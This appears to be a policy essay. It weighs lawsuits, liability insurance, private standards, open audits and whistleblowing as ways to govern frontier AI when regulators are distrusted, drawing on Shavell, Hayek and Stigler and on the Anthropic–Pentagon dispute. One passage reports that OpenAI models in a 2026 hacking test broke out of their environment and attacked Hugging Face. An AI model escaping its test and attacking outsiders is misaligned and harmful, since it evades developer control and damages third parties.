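# AI safety without trust in regulators: lawsuits, insurance, private standards, audits and whistleblowers

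## The problem and the five mechanisms

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the best known. These companies train a model on a very large body of data with a great deal of computing power, test what it can do, and then use it internally and in products they sell to businesses and the public. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). Developers with annual revenues above $500 million have heavier duties.

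Governments often respond to a dangerous technology by creating a regulator, an agency that writes or enforces safety rules. Congress may create one for AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists three serious bills, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. Some people who accept that the danger is real still oppose a regulator, because they think agencies are too ignorant, too slow, too easily captured by industry or too dangerous themselves. They usually propose some mix of tort liability, liability insurance, private standards bodies, open auditing and whistleblowing instead.

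### Who gets hurt

Some of the harm falls on users. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT are suing its maker, OpenAI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from the think tank CSIS, cites the case as one of several lawsuits that have alarmed insurers.

Third-party harm falls on people who did not make, buy or use the product. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the models hacked the infrastructure around the test, broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face went to the local police before it knew whose models were responsible, and announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. The immediate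 consequences were limited, but the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have done far more damage.

AI could also harm very many people at once. California's legislators set the threshold for a "catastrophic risk" at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. Most of the victims of such an incident would be third parties too.

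### Why customers do not demand enough safety

Economists have a standard explanation of why third parties fare worse than customers. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, contrasts a water heater that bursts and damages its buyer's property with a petrol tanker that crashes and explodes, setting fire to other vehicles and nearby homes. Buyers who know a heater tends to burst will add the likely damage to its price and go to a competitor, so the maker has a reason to build a better one even if no court would make it pay. Petrol buyers don't take the damage to other people's property into account when they compare prices. A fuel company that spends money on safer tankers has to charge more than a careless rival, and its customers get nothing for the difference.

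For much of the risk they create, frontier developers are in the position of the fuel company. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, gives the example of a rogue model that attacks some outside company and does no direct harm to its own developer or user. Customers have little reason to pay for protection against that, so their demand is too weak a signal to bring about enough spending on safety. (In the Hugging Face attack there was no customer to complain: the models were running in a test.)

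The gains from speed, on the other hand, go to the developer. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes a race for market share in which companies believe their survival is at stake and skew their research spending away from safety. Safety research also suffers from spillovers, because one firm pays for it up front and its rivals share the benefit. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and so has a stake in concluding that insurers can help, but the diagnosis draws on a long line of economic research on accidents in other industries.

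Developers do suffer some of the harm they cause. A disaster on the scale of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident would hurt the reputation of every AI company, including the careless one. But because they would all share the damage, each has less reason to spend money on preventing it. Users can't always protect themselves either. Shavell's argument about the water heater assumes that buyers know the risks, and he doubts that they do for complicated goods such as cars, drugs and machines, as opposed to hammers and can openers. A chatbot is surely a complicated good, so market pressure can fail to protect users too, though it protects them more than third parties, whom it hardly protects at all.

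### The five mechanisms

Tort liability is the legal duty to pay for harm wrongfully caused to another. The victim sues the developer, who pays damages if the victim wins. Courts sometimes add punitive damages, money beyond the victim's loss, to punish or deter. Damages come after the harm, but a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them.

How strong a reason a developer has to take care depends partly on the rule the court applies. Under negligence, a defendant pays only if it took less than reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however much care it took. Suppose a developer ran every safety test that a sensible company would run, and its model still broke into a hospital's computers. The hospital would probably lose a negligence case, but it would win under strict liability if it could prove that the model did the damage. Negligence is the normal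 rule in English-speaking countries, where courts reserve strict liability for a few fields such as blasting and wild animals. Under either rule, the court has to establish the cause and size of the loss, but under negligence it must also work out what precautions the defendant took and which ones it ought to have taken. Some precautions are hard to observe, such as how often a driver looks in the rear-view mirror, an example Shavell gives. A defendant who knows that the court will never find out about a precaution has little reason to take it.

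Liability insurance is a contract under which an insurer collects a premium and pays the damages that its client owes to others. The insurer pays only up to a limit, and it may add an exclusion, a clause that denies cover for a named kind of loss. Trout cites an estimate that insurers supply 90 per cent of all the money that tort victims receive. Because claims cost an insurer money, it may inspect its clients, set conditions or charge riskier clients more, so it can act before any harm occurs.

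Insurance can also increase risk through moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. A developer with generous cover has less to fear from a lawsuit than one with none. Insurers try to counter this by leaving part of each loss with the client and monitoring what the client does. Their success varies a good deal by industry.

Insurance may ease a further difficulty, which is that some people and firms cannot pay in full what a court says they owe. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, called them "judgment proof". A company worth $1 billion loses the same $1 billion whether it causes $2 billion of damage or $200 billion, so the larger disaster deters it no more than the smaller. If the law requires that company to insure, it has to pay a premium now, and a premium that rises with the risk gives it a reason to be careful. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum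 asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that such a requirement tends to improve incentives when insurers can observe how careful the client is, and to weaken them when insurers cannot. Trout points out that the company is unlikely to buy the cover voluntarily, because it would be paying to insure against damages it could not be made to pay anyway.

A private standards body is a non-government organisation that writes technical safety rules and may certify that firms or products meet them. American fire and building codes come from such bodies, mainly the International Code Council and the National Fire Protection Association, which fire insurers founded in 1896. Their model codes become law only when a state or local government adopts them. CSIS notes that governments almost always do, partly because insurers grade each community on how rigorously it enforces the codes.

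An open audit is an outside examination that a company cannot veto and whose methods and findings are published. The auditor studies the developer's models, tests and records, then reports whether they support its safety claims. More commonly, a company hires an expert and keeps the report private. According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. Those auditors might not be free to publish.

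A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, such as a manager, an official or a journalist. The report may come before anyone is hurt or long afterwards. Whistleblowers risk dismissal or worse, so legislators offer them protection. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that SB 53 protects people who tell regulators or their employers about dangers to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about violations of the law. The public may hear very little of what they report, because the bill's text in AGORA exempts these reports, and the incident reports developers must file, from California's public-records law. It leaves state officials to produce anonymised yearly summaries from 2027.

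The five mechanisms differ in whether they act before or after harm, who pays if they fail to prevent it, and who learns what happened.

| Mechanism | Before or after harm? | Who pays if it fails? | Who learns what happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tort liability | After, though the threat works before | The developer, if the victim wins and the developer has the money; otherwise the victim | The two sides and the court; the public, if the case reaches an open trial |
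| Liability insurance | Before, through prices and conditions; after, through payment | The insurer up to the policy limit, then the developer | The insurer and its client |
| Private standards body | Before | The victim, unless a court shifts the loss | Often nobody outside the firm |
| Open audit | Mostly before | The victim, unless a court shifts the loss; the auditor risks its reputation | Anyone who reads the report |
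| Whistleblowing | Either | The victim, and often the whistleblower | Whoever receives the report |

Only tort liability and insurance compensate victims. Standards bodies, auditors and whistleblowers produce rules or information, which protect people only if a customer, insurer, court or official acts on them.

### The rule, the check, the result and the money

People who discuss private governance often confuse standards, audits, certificates and insurance. Suppose a standards body writes a standard that requires developers to test a model's hacking ability only on machines with no internet connection. In an audit, an outsider visits a developer, examines the machines and reads the logs. If everything is in order, she signs a certificate saying so. Insurance is a firm's promise to pay for the damage if a model gets out anyway.

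Any of these mechanisms can exist without the others, and many problems arise when one is missing or weak. If nobody audits, the public has only the developer's word that it follows the standard. A careful audit against a weak standard produces a certificate that is accurate but nearly worthless. Certificates also go out of date, because the company may train a new model after the audit. Weil stresses the difference in what auditors and insurers stand to lose. An auditor who passes a dangerous developer may be embarrassed or, at worst, lose a licence, while an insurer who makes the same mistake pays the claims and remains exposed for as long as the policy runs. In practice, one organisation may do several of these jobs. Standards bodies certify products, and insurers sometimes write their own rules and send their own inspectors.

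### How the mechanisms depend on each other

Insurance can do little to discipline AI companies that are not liable for the harm they cause. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, a set of comments on that group's draft, objected to its suggestion that insurance alone would make AI companies bear the cost of the risks they impose on others. A company that does not expect to pay for harm to its customers or third parties has no reason to insure against it. Requiring insurance would not solve the problem. If gaps in the law, a special immunity, a federal override or lack of enforcement keeps victims from collecting damages, insurers have few claims to pay and their prices stop following the risk. Trout, starting from the insurers' side, also concludes that insurers can discipline companies only as far as liability extends. *Acting with AI* (2026),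 a paper on tort law for AI agents, distinguishes insurance, which handles who pays, from liability, which concerns who is responsible and why. Both also need help from the other mechanisms. A court deciding what reasonable care means can look to a published standard. An insurer setting a price needs to see inside the client's business, but according to CSIS, insurers currently cannot tell which models their clients run or whether the safety controls they describe exist. Audits could supply some of that information, and whistleblowers can reveal what auditors missed.

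Weil and Arnold think information would not be enough without lawsuits. They cite climate change, where reasonably clear science over several decades has not brought fossil-fuel companies' incentives into line with the public interest. For carbon they favour a price charged in advance. They argue that nobody can measure the risk from an AI model well enough to tax it, but that it will generally be feasible to trace a harm to a particular system afterwards and make its developer pay. Their argument depends heavily on being able to trace the harm, and Hugging Face, itself an AI company, called the police before it knew whose models had attacked it.

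## What it means to distrust a regulator

Sceptics tend not to distinguish between their four complaints about regulators: ignorance, capture, slowness and abuse of power. Any of these can be true without the others, and they call for different remedies.

### Agencies know too little

The classic argument from ignorance comes from a debate about economic planning. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that no central authority could run an economy well, because the facts it would need never exist in one place. A shipper knows which steamers are sailing half empty this week, and an estate agent knows which opportunities will be gone tomorrow. Statistics can't convey this knowledge to a planner, because compiling them means lumping together things that differ in ways that matter to the decision. Hayek therefore wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot".

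Hadfield and Freedman write in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that the people who understand AI best are overwhelmingly those who build and sell it, and that much of what they know is proprietary. An engineer at a frontier developer may know which test the team cut short to meet a release date, while an official may see just the finished model and the documents the developer sends.

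Hayek's argument applies only partly to AI. He conceded that a body of well-chosen experts may be best placed to command scientific knowledge, though someone still has to choose them. Judging whether a model could help a terrorist make a weapon is closer to science than to local knowledge such as which steamer is half-empty, and government laboratories know more about some weapons than any AI company does. Being on the spot also has limits, since OpenAI's models escaped from a test that OpenAI itself was running and attacked Hugging Face.

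Hayek also saw that the man on the spot needs information from elsewhere, which in a market he gets from prices. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of users economise without learning why. But a frontier developer has no market price from which to learn what its risks cost strangers. It could learn this from court-ordered damages after an accident, or from an insurance premium beforehand. Someone who takes Hayek seriously therefore has a reason to want liability and insurance, not merely to leave developers alone.

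### Agencies serve the industry

Regulatory capture is the state of an agency that serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that this was the normal outcome. As a rule, he wrote, regulation is "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. (Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation*, point out that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article.)

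Stigler started from the fact that the state can coerce people and firms cannot. An industry that borrows this power can do things it could not do alone, such as shut out competitors. When he wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. In the early 1930s, when lorries were taking freight from the railways, Texas and Louisiana let a lorry carry 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

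In *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, 2022), a collection of reassessments of the theory, the economist Sam Peltzman gives the standard explanation for why voters put up with this. Each consumer loses too little from a bad regulation to bother learning about it, while producers have a great deal at stake and are few enough to organise. On this view, a licensing agency for AI would end up protecting the companies that can afford large compliance departments from those that can't, and might do little for safety.

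In the same collection, Cass Sunstein, who oversaw the White House's review of federal regulations from 2009 to 2012, calls Stigler's general claim false. One of his counterexamples is a 2014 rule that required rear-view cameras in new cars. Officials expected it to cost more than $600 million a year, and carmakers fought it hard. Peltzman is friendlier to the theory but concedes that industries often resist new regulation, perhaps in most cases. He thinks the theory better describes what happens once an agency exists, when the industry will always get a hearing and other interests have to organise to get one.

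Peltzman's modest version is more plausible than Stigler's, but it is still a problem for anyone designing an AI regulator. Congress could create the agency over the developers' objections, and ten years later the developers could be shaping its decisions without having to bribe or threaten an official. Sunstein describes "epistemic capture", in which regulators believe only part of the truth, often because of whom they hear from. An agency that knows less than the developers will have to learn from them, which makes this kind of capture more likely.

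### Agencies are slow

Scholars call the gap between fast technology and slow institutions the pacing problem. Hadfield and Freedman say AI development cycles take weeks and months, while regulators take years. Delay raises costs in any industry. Stigler cited a finding that natural gas sold across state lines cost 5 to 6 per cent more than gas sold within one state because of the administrative costs of federal review, including delay. In AI, the greater danger is probably that rules are based on the models of two years ago.

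Much of the delay is deliberate, though. Before an American agency makes a rule, it usually has to publish a proposal, take objections and give reasons that a court can review. These steps protect regulated companies as well as the public. Officials who skip them can act within days, as happened to Anthropic in February 2026.

### Agencies abuse their power

Some sceptics fear that officials will use whatever power they have to punish critics or extract favours. The best recent evidence comes from a dispute over military contracts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The contract terms barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those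 two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued from local knowledge. He said the company knew how its models behaved and where they failed, and did not think Claude was safe for either use.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts what followed. On 24 February Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would name it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might expose the military to sabotage or spying. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic endangers national security and the second that it is essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. About an hour before the deadline, President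 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military, and formally designated it a supply-chain risk on 3 March.

The government relied on two statutes, so Anthropic went to two courts. On 27 August the California judge ruled that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and broken the procurement statute. The government's lawyers had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model, and nobody disputed that Anthropic had no back door into it once the military was using it. That left the government's claim that the Pentagon could not "trust" a company that criticised it in the press. The judge accepted that the Pentagon may buy AI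 from whomever it likes. According to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*, she permanently barred the administration from enforcing the measures before her.

The government won the other case, which concerned a 2018 procurement security law. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing work the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The decision lets the Pentagon go on removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to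 Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Pentagon's head "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

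Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors would never hold a veto over the military, and many people would agree that a supplier shouldn't have one. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to change supplier, but it hardly justifies forbidding a defence contractor to use Claude for its payroll.

The episode's relevance to AI regulation is less clear, because the Pentagon was acting as a customer and not as a safety regulator. Still, officials used the power they had to press a company to drop a safety restriction, and the power to license its models would have given them more leverage. On the other hand, the lack of an AI licensing agency in the United States in February 2026 did not protect Anthropic, because the government used existing laws. The limited protection the company got came from a federal judge.

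### Different complaints, different remedies

Someone who mainly thinks that agencies are ignorant should favour insurers and expert auditors, who can inspect a company and hire people who understand what they find. Courts are a less obvious choice, since a judge or juror will probably know less about AI than a specialist agency would. Strict liability reduces this problem because the court doesn't have to judge the developer's precautions. Ignorance is also the easiest complaint for a government to address, since it could pay higher salaries or require companies to buy outside expertise.

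Capture is harder to fix with expertise, because the experts often come from the industry and hope to return to it. A sceptic who worries about capture should want many separate people to make the decisions, so that nobody can win them all over at once. Juries fit, since each one hears a single case and then disbands. Whistleblowers and open audits also help, because they give the public information that a captured official might withhold. A single standards body run by the largest developers looks much worse.

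If speed is the main concern, private standards bodies and insurers look attractive because they can change a rule or a policy condition without an act of Congress. Lawsuits look less attractive because they are slow. Anthropic asked for its case to be expedited and still waited more than six months for the appeals court's decision, even though the case depended mostly on documents. A victim who has to trace an injury to a particular model may wait much longer, although a developer that expects to be sued can start taking precautions now.

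People who fear that officials will abuse their power have a reason to object to any licence the state can revoke. The objection is largely the same whether the licence belongs to a developer or to a private body that checks developers, because an official who can close the checker can also pressure it. Hadfield and Freedman want the state to license private verifiers, and they regard revocation as a virtue because the power to grant and withdraw licences separates accredited oversight from industry self-regulation. Someone who has just read about Hegseth's ultimatum may see the same power as the scheme's weak point. Both sides understand the power correctly but disagree about whether a careless developer or a vindictive official is the greater danger.

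People don't always choose the remedy that fits their complaint. In the Washington Examiner's *AI governance at a crossroads*, the economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye hopes for AI governance "insulated from politicians". But he recommends a plan by the policy analyst Dean Ball in which the federal government would license private governing bodies and oversee the whole network of them.

### How much of the state each mechanism needs

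Private mechanisms differ a good deal in how much they depend on government. The table lists them from least to most dependent.

| Level | What the state does | What can work there |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation and contract | Nothing, as long as people keep their word | Voluntary standards; audits a developer agrees to; a leak to a journalist |
| Courts alone | Judges hear claims, order evidence and enforce payment | Tort liability under judge-made law; insurance a developer chooses to buy |
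| A statute that creates private rights | Legislators write a new right, and private people sue to enforce it | A strict liability law for AI; a dismissed whistleblower's right to sue |
| A legal mandate | Legislators impose a duty, and officials punish those who ignore it | Compulsory insurance; compulsory audits; private codes that become law |
| A state licence | Officials decide who may operate, and may change their minds | Licensed verifiers or auditors; licensed developers |
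| Direct agency rules | Officials write the rules, check compliance and can block a model | A regulator such as the one Congress may create |

Most of the five mechanisms can operate at more than one level, depending on their design. A whistleblower can call a reporter without the state's help, but she needs a statute to get her job back. A standard may start as advice and become law when a state adopts it, as fire codes do. Insurance varies the most. A developer can buy it voluntarily, with only the courts to enforce the policy, but judgment-proof developers have little reason to do so, so the case for insurance is strongest where the law requires it.

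Tort liability relies on government power, so it is wrong to describe it as an alternative to government. Suppose a hospital sues a developer whose model broke into the hospital's computers. The developer won't volunteer its test logs, so the hospital obtains a subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence or to testify. If the hospital wins and the developer refuses to pay, officers of the court can seize the developer's assets. At each step the state uses the same power to coerce that Stigler thought industries were keen to use for themselves. Hadfield and Freedman note that liability rules "are an exercise of public authority".

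There are still good reasons to fear a court less than an agency. A judge can't punish a company unless someone brings a case. The court hears both sides, usually in public, and a higher court can reverse its decision. But the Anthropic rulings show that judges may defer to the government when it invokes national security. In April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation during the case, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war.

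Compulsory insurance requires even more state involvement. Legislators have to set the minimum cover and decide which policies count, and somebody has to stop uninsured developers from training models. An official who can disqualify an insurer's policies has a power much like that of revoking a licence. Anyone who fears abuse of that power will want the legislature to write these conditions into the statute and leave officials little discretion.

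### Doing without courts

A few libertarians think private order can replace the courts too. The economist Edward Stringham, in *Private Governance* (2015), draws much of his evidence from the history of stock markets. In seventeenth-century Amsterdam, the courts would not enforce many of the more complicated share trades, but brokers kept making them because anyone who broke his word soon had nobody to trade with. London's brokers met in coffeehouses and later formed a club that could shut out defaulters.

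David Friedman went further in *The Machinery of Freedom* (1973), imagining a society in which people hire competing private firms to protect them. If one firm's client accuses another's of theft, the firms take the dispute to a private arbitrator they agreed on in advance, because fighting would cost both more. Customers would choose between firms partly by the law their arbitrators apply.

The main objection in the case of AI is that many victims never contracted with the firm that hurt them. Stringham's evidence comes mainly from people who chose to trade with each other and hoped to do so again, such as Amsterdam brokers, who could refuse to deal with a cheat. The hospital in the example above never dealt with the developer, so it has no business to take elsewhere, and neither side has agreed to an arbitrator.

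Friedman's answer for strangers is that the hospital's protection firm would demand arbitration from the developer's firm, which would agree because it will want the same cooperation in future disputes. This works only if the two firms are fairly evenly matched, expect many more disputes and know whom to accuse. We can't safely assume any of this after a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer or that nobody can trace. Friedman himself called national defence the hard problem, because a firm that defends one household from invasion also defends the neighbours, even if they don't pay. Preventing an AI catastrophe is hard for the same reason, since it also protects people who haven't paid for it.

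Hadfield and Freedman's examples of successful private governance suggest its limits. American railways agreed on time zones, track gauges and signalling among themselves. Each railway gained by adopting the common standard, so little enforcement was needed. A developer gains no such advantage from protecting strangers. Even in stockbroking, Stringham's favourite case, the private US regulator, FINRA, now works under a government agency's supervision. Stringham could reply that the government took over something that already worked. That may be true of brokers' dealings with each other, but it doesn't help the hospital.

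### Private bodies can be captured too

Critics of private governance point out that companies can capture private overseers as easily as public ones. Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher, compares private overseers to credit rating agencies in The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*. The agencies, which are private firms, gave good ratings to very risky loans before the 2008 financial crisis and came under serious scrutiny only after the crash. Stigler's reasoning would lead one to expect such capture, because developers care intensely about what an AI safety standard requires and can send engineers to every committee meeting, while the public does not attend. Hayek also objected to delegating planning to organised industries. He described it as monopoly under another name, and thought that few people liked it when they saw it.

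The usual defence of private bodies is that a captured one does less damage, because it can't force anyone to obey. This is convincing at the top of the table, where a developer can ignore a standard it dislikes and a customer who distrusts a certificate can ask for a better one. It is much less convincing further down, because once a certificate protects its holder from lawsuits, or nobody may sell a model without one, capturing the certifier is as worthwhile as capturing an agency.

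*Regulation, competition, and the social control of business* argues that efficiency depends more on whether an institution is centralised, and whether anyone can contest it, than on whether it is an agency, a court or a private body. That seems right, but competition alone is not enough. The rating agencies competed with one another for fees from the firms whose securities they rated. Competition helps if the overseer's customers want the truth, or if the overseer loses its own money when it is wrong, as an insurer does.

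Leicht also worries that handing the work to private bodies will make the state worse at it. Officials who no longer need to follow the technology will lose touch with the people who do. They would then be less able to notice that a private overseer had been captured, and less ready to act in an emergency that only a government could handle.

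## Tort liability and its record in other industries

Tort liability has a longer record and a better-developed theory than the other four mechanisms. The evidence from hospitals, small aircraft and consumer products is much less clear-cut than the theory.

### How damages change a firm's choices

A hypothetical company's work carries a 2 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that would do $5 billion of damage to other people. A precaution costing $2 million a year would cut the chance to 1 in 1,000. The expected harm, which is the loss multiplied by its probability, would fall from $10 million a year to $5 million. The precaution would therefore prevent $5 million of expected harm a year for $2 million.

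If the company owes the victims nothing, it has little reason to spend the money on the precaution. If it has to pay for all the damage, the precaution saves it the $5 million and leaves it $3 million a year ahead. The company's own engineers and accountants can find the precaution and do the sum, so no official has to know that it exists.

In practice companies expect to pay for only part of the harm they do. Some victims never learn who injured them, some don't sue, and some lose cases they ought to win. If the company expects to pay 30 cents for each dollar of harm, the precaution saves it only $1.5 million in damages, and it will keep its $2 million. It has to expect to pay at least 40 cents in the dollar before the precaution is worth buying. (A company with assets of less than $2 billion wouldn't buy it either, because it can't lose more than it has.)

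When some victims don't sue, courts could compensate by raising the damages in the cases that succeed. If half the victims sue, each could receive double damages. Punitive damages seem suited to this, but American courts normally award them only on proof of malice or recklessness, as Weil (2024) notes in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*.

### Negligence and strict liability

The best-known definition of negligence comes from a barge that broke loose in New York harbour in 1944 and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. He compared the burden of the precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). The owner was careless if

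B < P × L

Few precautions eliminate a risk, so economists usually read P as the amount by which the precaution reduces the probability of harm. In the example above, B is $2 million and P × L is $5 million (0.001 × $5 billion), so a company that skipped the precaution would be negligent.

The Hand formula and strict liability recommend the same precaution here, but they leave the company with different bills.

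| Expected yearly cost to the company | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | Nothing | $2 million |
| Strict liability | $10 million | $7 million |
| Negligence | $10 million | $2 million |

Under negligence, a careful company owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so the precaution leaves it $8 million better off instead of $3 million. The company would therefore buy the precaution even if victims sued so seldom that it expected to pay only a fifth of the damages. But this holds only if the court knows about the precaution, can tell whether the company took it and does the sum correctly.

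Victims have to prove more under negligence than under strict liability. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, list four things a patient must show to win a malpractice case: the doctor had a duty to treat her, he fell short of professional standards, this caused her injury, and she suffered damage a court can remedy. Under strict liability, a victim doesn't have to show that the defendant fell short, but she must still prove causation, which may be the hardest part of a case about AI.

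Weil prefers strict liability for AI because under a negligence rule, a developer could escape liability by following current practice, without looking for anything better. Courts generally judge reasonable care by well-established practices, and nobody has yet established how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe. Under strict liability, a developer would gain from inventing new precautions, even ones that courts don't yet know about.

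The choice between negligence and strict liability also affects how much of a risky activity firms undertake. Suppose the company could open a second, identical operation that would earn $3 million a year after paying for the precaution but still do $5 million of expected harm. The company would open it under negligence, because it has taken reasonable care and the victims bear the loss, but not under strict liability, because the expected damages would exceed the earnings. Courts in negligence cases rarely consider whether a carefully run business should have been smaller. For a frontier developer, the equivalent decisions include how many models to release and how widely to deploy them.

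When victims can also prevent accidents, strict liability gives them too little reason to be careful, because the maker pays for the whole loss. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) uses a model in which the maker bears a share *s* of the loss L and the product's owner bears the rest. The maker takes care as if an accident cost *s*L, and the owner as if it cost (1 − *s*)L. The best result requires both to act as if it cost the whole of L, and no split of the loss achieves this. Victims' weaker incentive to take care matters a good deal for aeroplanes and much less for a hospital whose computers are attacked by an AI model it never used.

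Critics also worry that strict liability would hold back innovation. Weil replies that it discourages only projects whose risks exceed their benefits, and that if AI benefits people who don't pay for it, the government should subsidise it directly. His answer depends on courts measuring harm fairly accurately. If they regularly award too much, or blame the wrong company, strict liability will discourage some worthwhile projects.

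### When liability beats regulation

The standard framework for choosing between lawsuits and rules comes from Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He argued that liability does better under four conditions:

- Firms know more than the regulator about the risks and the cost of reducing them.
- Firms can pay for the harm they might do.
- Victims are likely to sue.
- Lawsuits cost less to run than an agency.

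Shavell thought that liability usually has the advantage in knowledge and running costs. A firm tends to understand its own business better than an official does, and courts act only after someone has been hurt, while an agency has to inspect careful and careless firms alike. Regulation often has the advantage where a firm may be unable to pay for the harm it causes or may never be sued. Victims may not sue if the harm is spread thinly over many people, takes years to appear or is difficult to trace. He concluded that society would often do best to use both.

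Developers of frontier AI know more about its risks than regulators do, as Hayek's followers argue, and this favors liability. But developers are unlikely to be able to pay for the worst accidents, which weakens the case for it. Lawsuits would be likely if harms from AI are fairly traceable, as Weil predicts. People who want to rely on liability because they distrust agencies are in effect betting that developers' knowledge matters more than Shavell's other conditions. His theory can't show whether they are right, because it doesn't measure the size of each effect.

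### Hospitals

Most of the evidence comes from medicine, because American states keep changing their malpractice laws. Many have capped noneconomic damages, the money a victim receives for pain and suffering. If liability makes people more careful, doctors and hospitals should become less careful after a cap.

Zabinski and Black (2022) found just that in *The deterrent effect of tort law*. They studied five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005: Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas. They measured safety with indicators, developed by a federal health agency, that use hospital billing records to identify injuries that were probably preventable. They then compared the change in these states with that in states without new caps over the same years, so that any nationwide trend would cancel out.

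Their working paper, which used 26 comparison states, reported that preventable injuries rose by 10 to 15 per cent across a broad range of types. The rise was gradual, which is consistent with hospitals slowly letting their standards slip. Deaths did not visibly increase, and Zabinski and Black thought most of the extra mistakes were not serious enough to kill.

The law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom, who reviewed the working paper for Jotwell in 2015, found the result surprising because so little of the cost of malpractice reaches careless doctors. Only about 2 per cent of negligently injured patients sue, and one in six good claims wins nothing. Most doctors have insurance, and their premiums don't usually depend on their own record. She also noted that billing records miss many injuries. Zabinski and Black conceded that some other change in those five states might explain the rise.

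Most other researchers have not found such an effect. Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, reviewed 37 studies and concluded that greater liability, at least in its current form, was not associated with better care. Courtemanche and Garuccio reached a similar conclusion about caps after collecting more than 100 pieces of evidence on the effects of malpractice reforms. (The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members have an interest in caps, supported their work.)

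These reviews are weaker evidence against deterrence than they seem. A study can find no effect because there is none or because its data are too noisy to reveal one, and Courtemanche and Garuccio say it is often hard to tell which. *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), an editorial published with the Mello review, warned that the review had pooled subtle legal changes with different measures of liability, such as claims and premiums, which may have biased it towards finding no effect. Many earlier studies also looked mainly at deaths, and Zabinski and Black did not find a rise in deaths either. The studies do disagree about non-fatal injuries, but there is less evidence on these. Among 12 studies in the Mello review that used other measures, such as safety indicators and patient satisfaction, seven found no association with liability and five found one in some of their analyses.

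### Patients who could not sue

A cap only reduces damages, but *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) examines a setting in which there was no liability for some patients' care. During the study period, 2003 to 2013, active-duty members of the American armed forces could not sue over negligent treatment in a military hospital. Their families could, and so could anyone the military health system sent to a civilian hospital.

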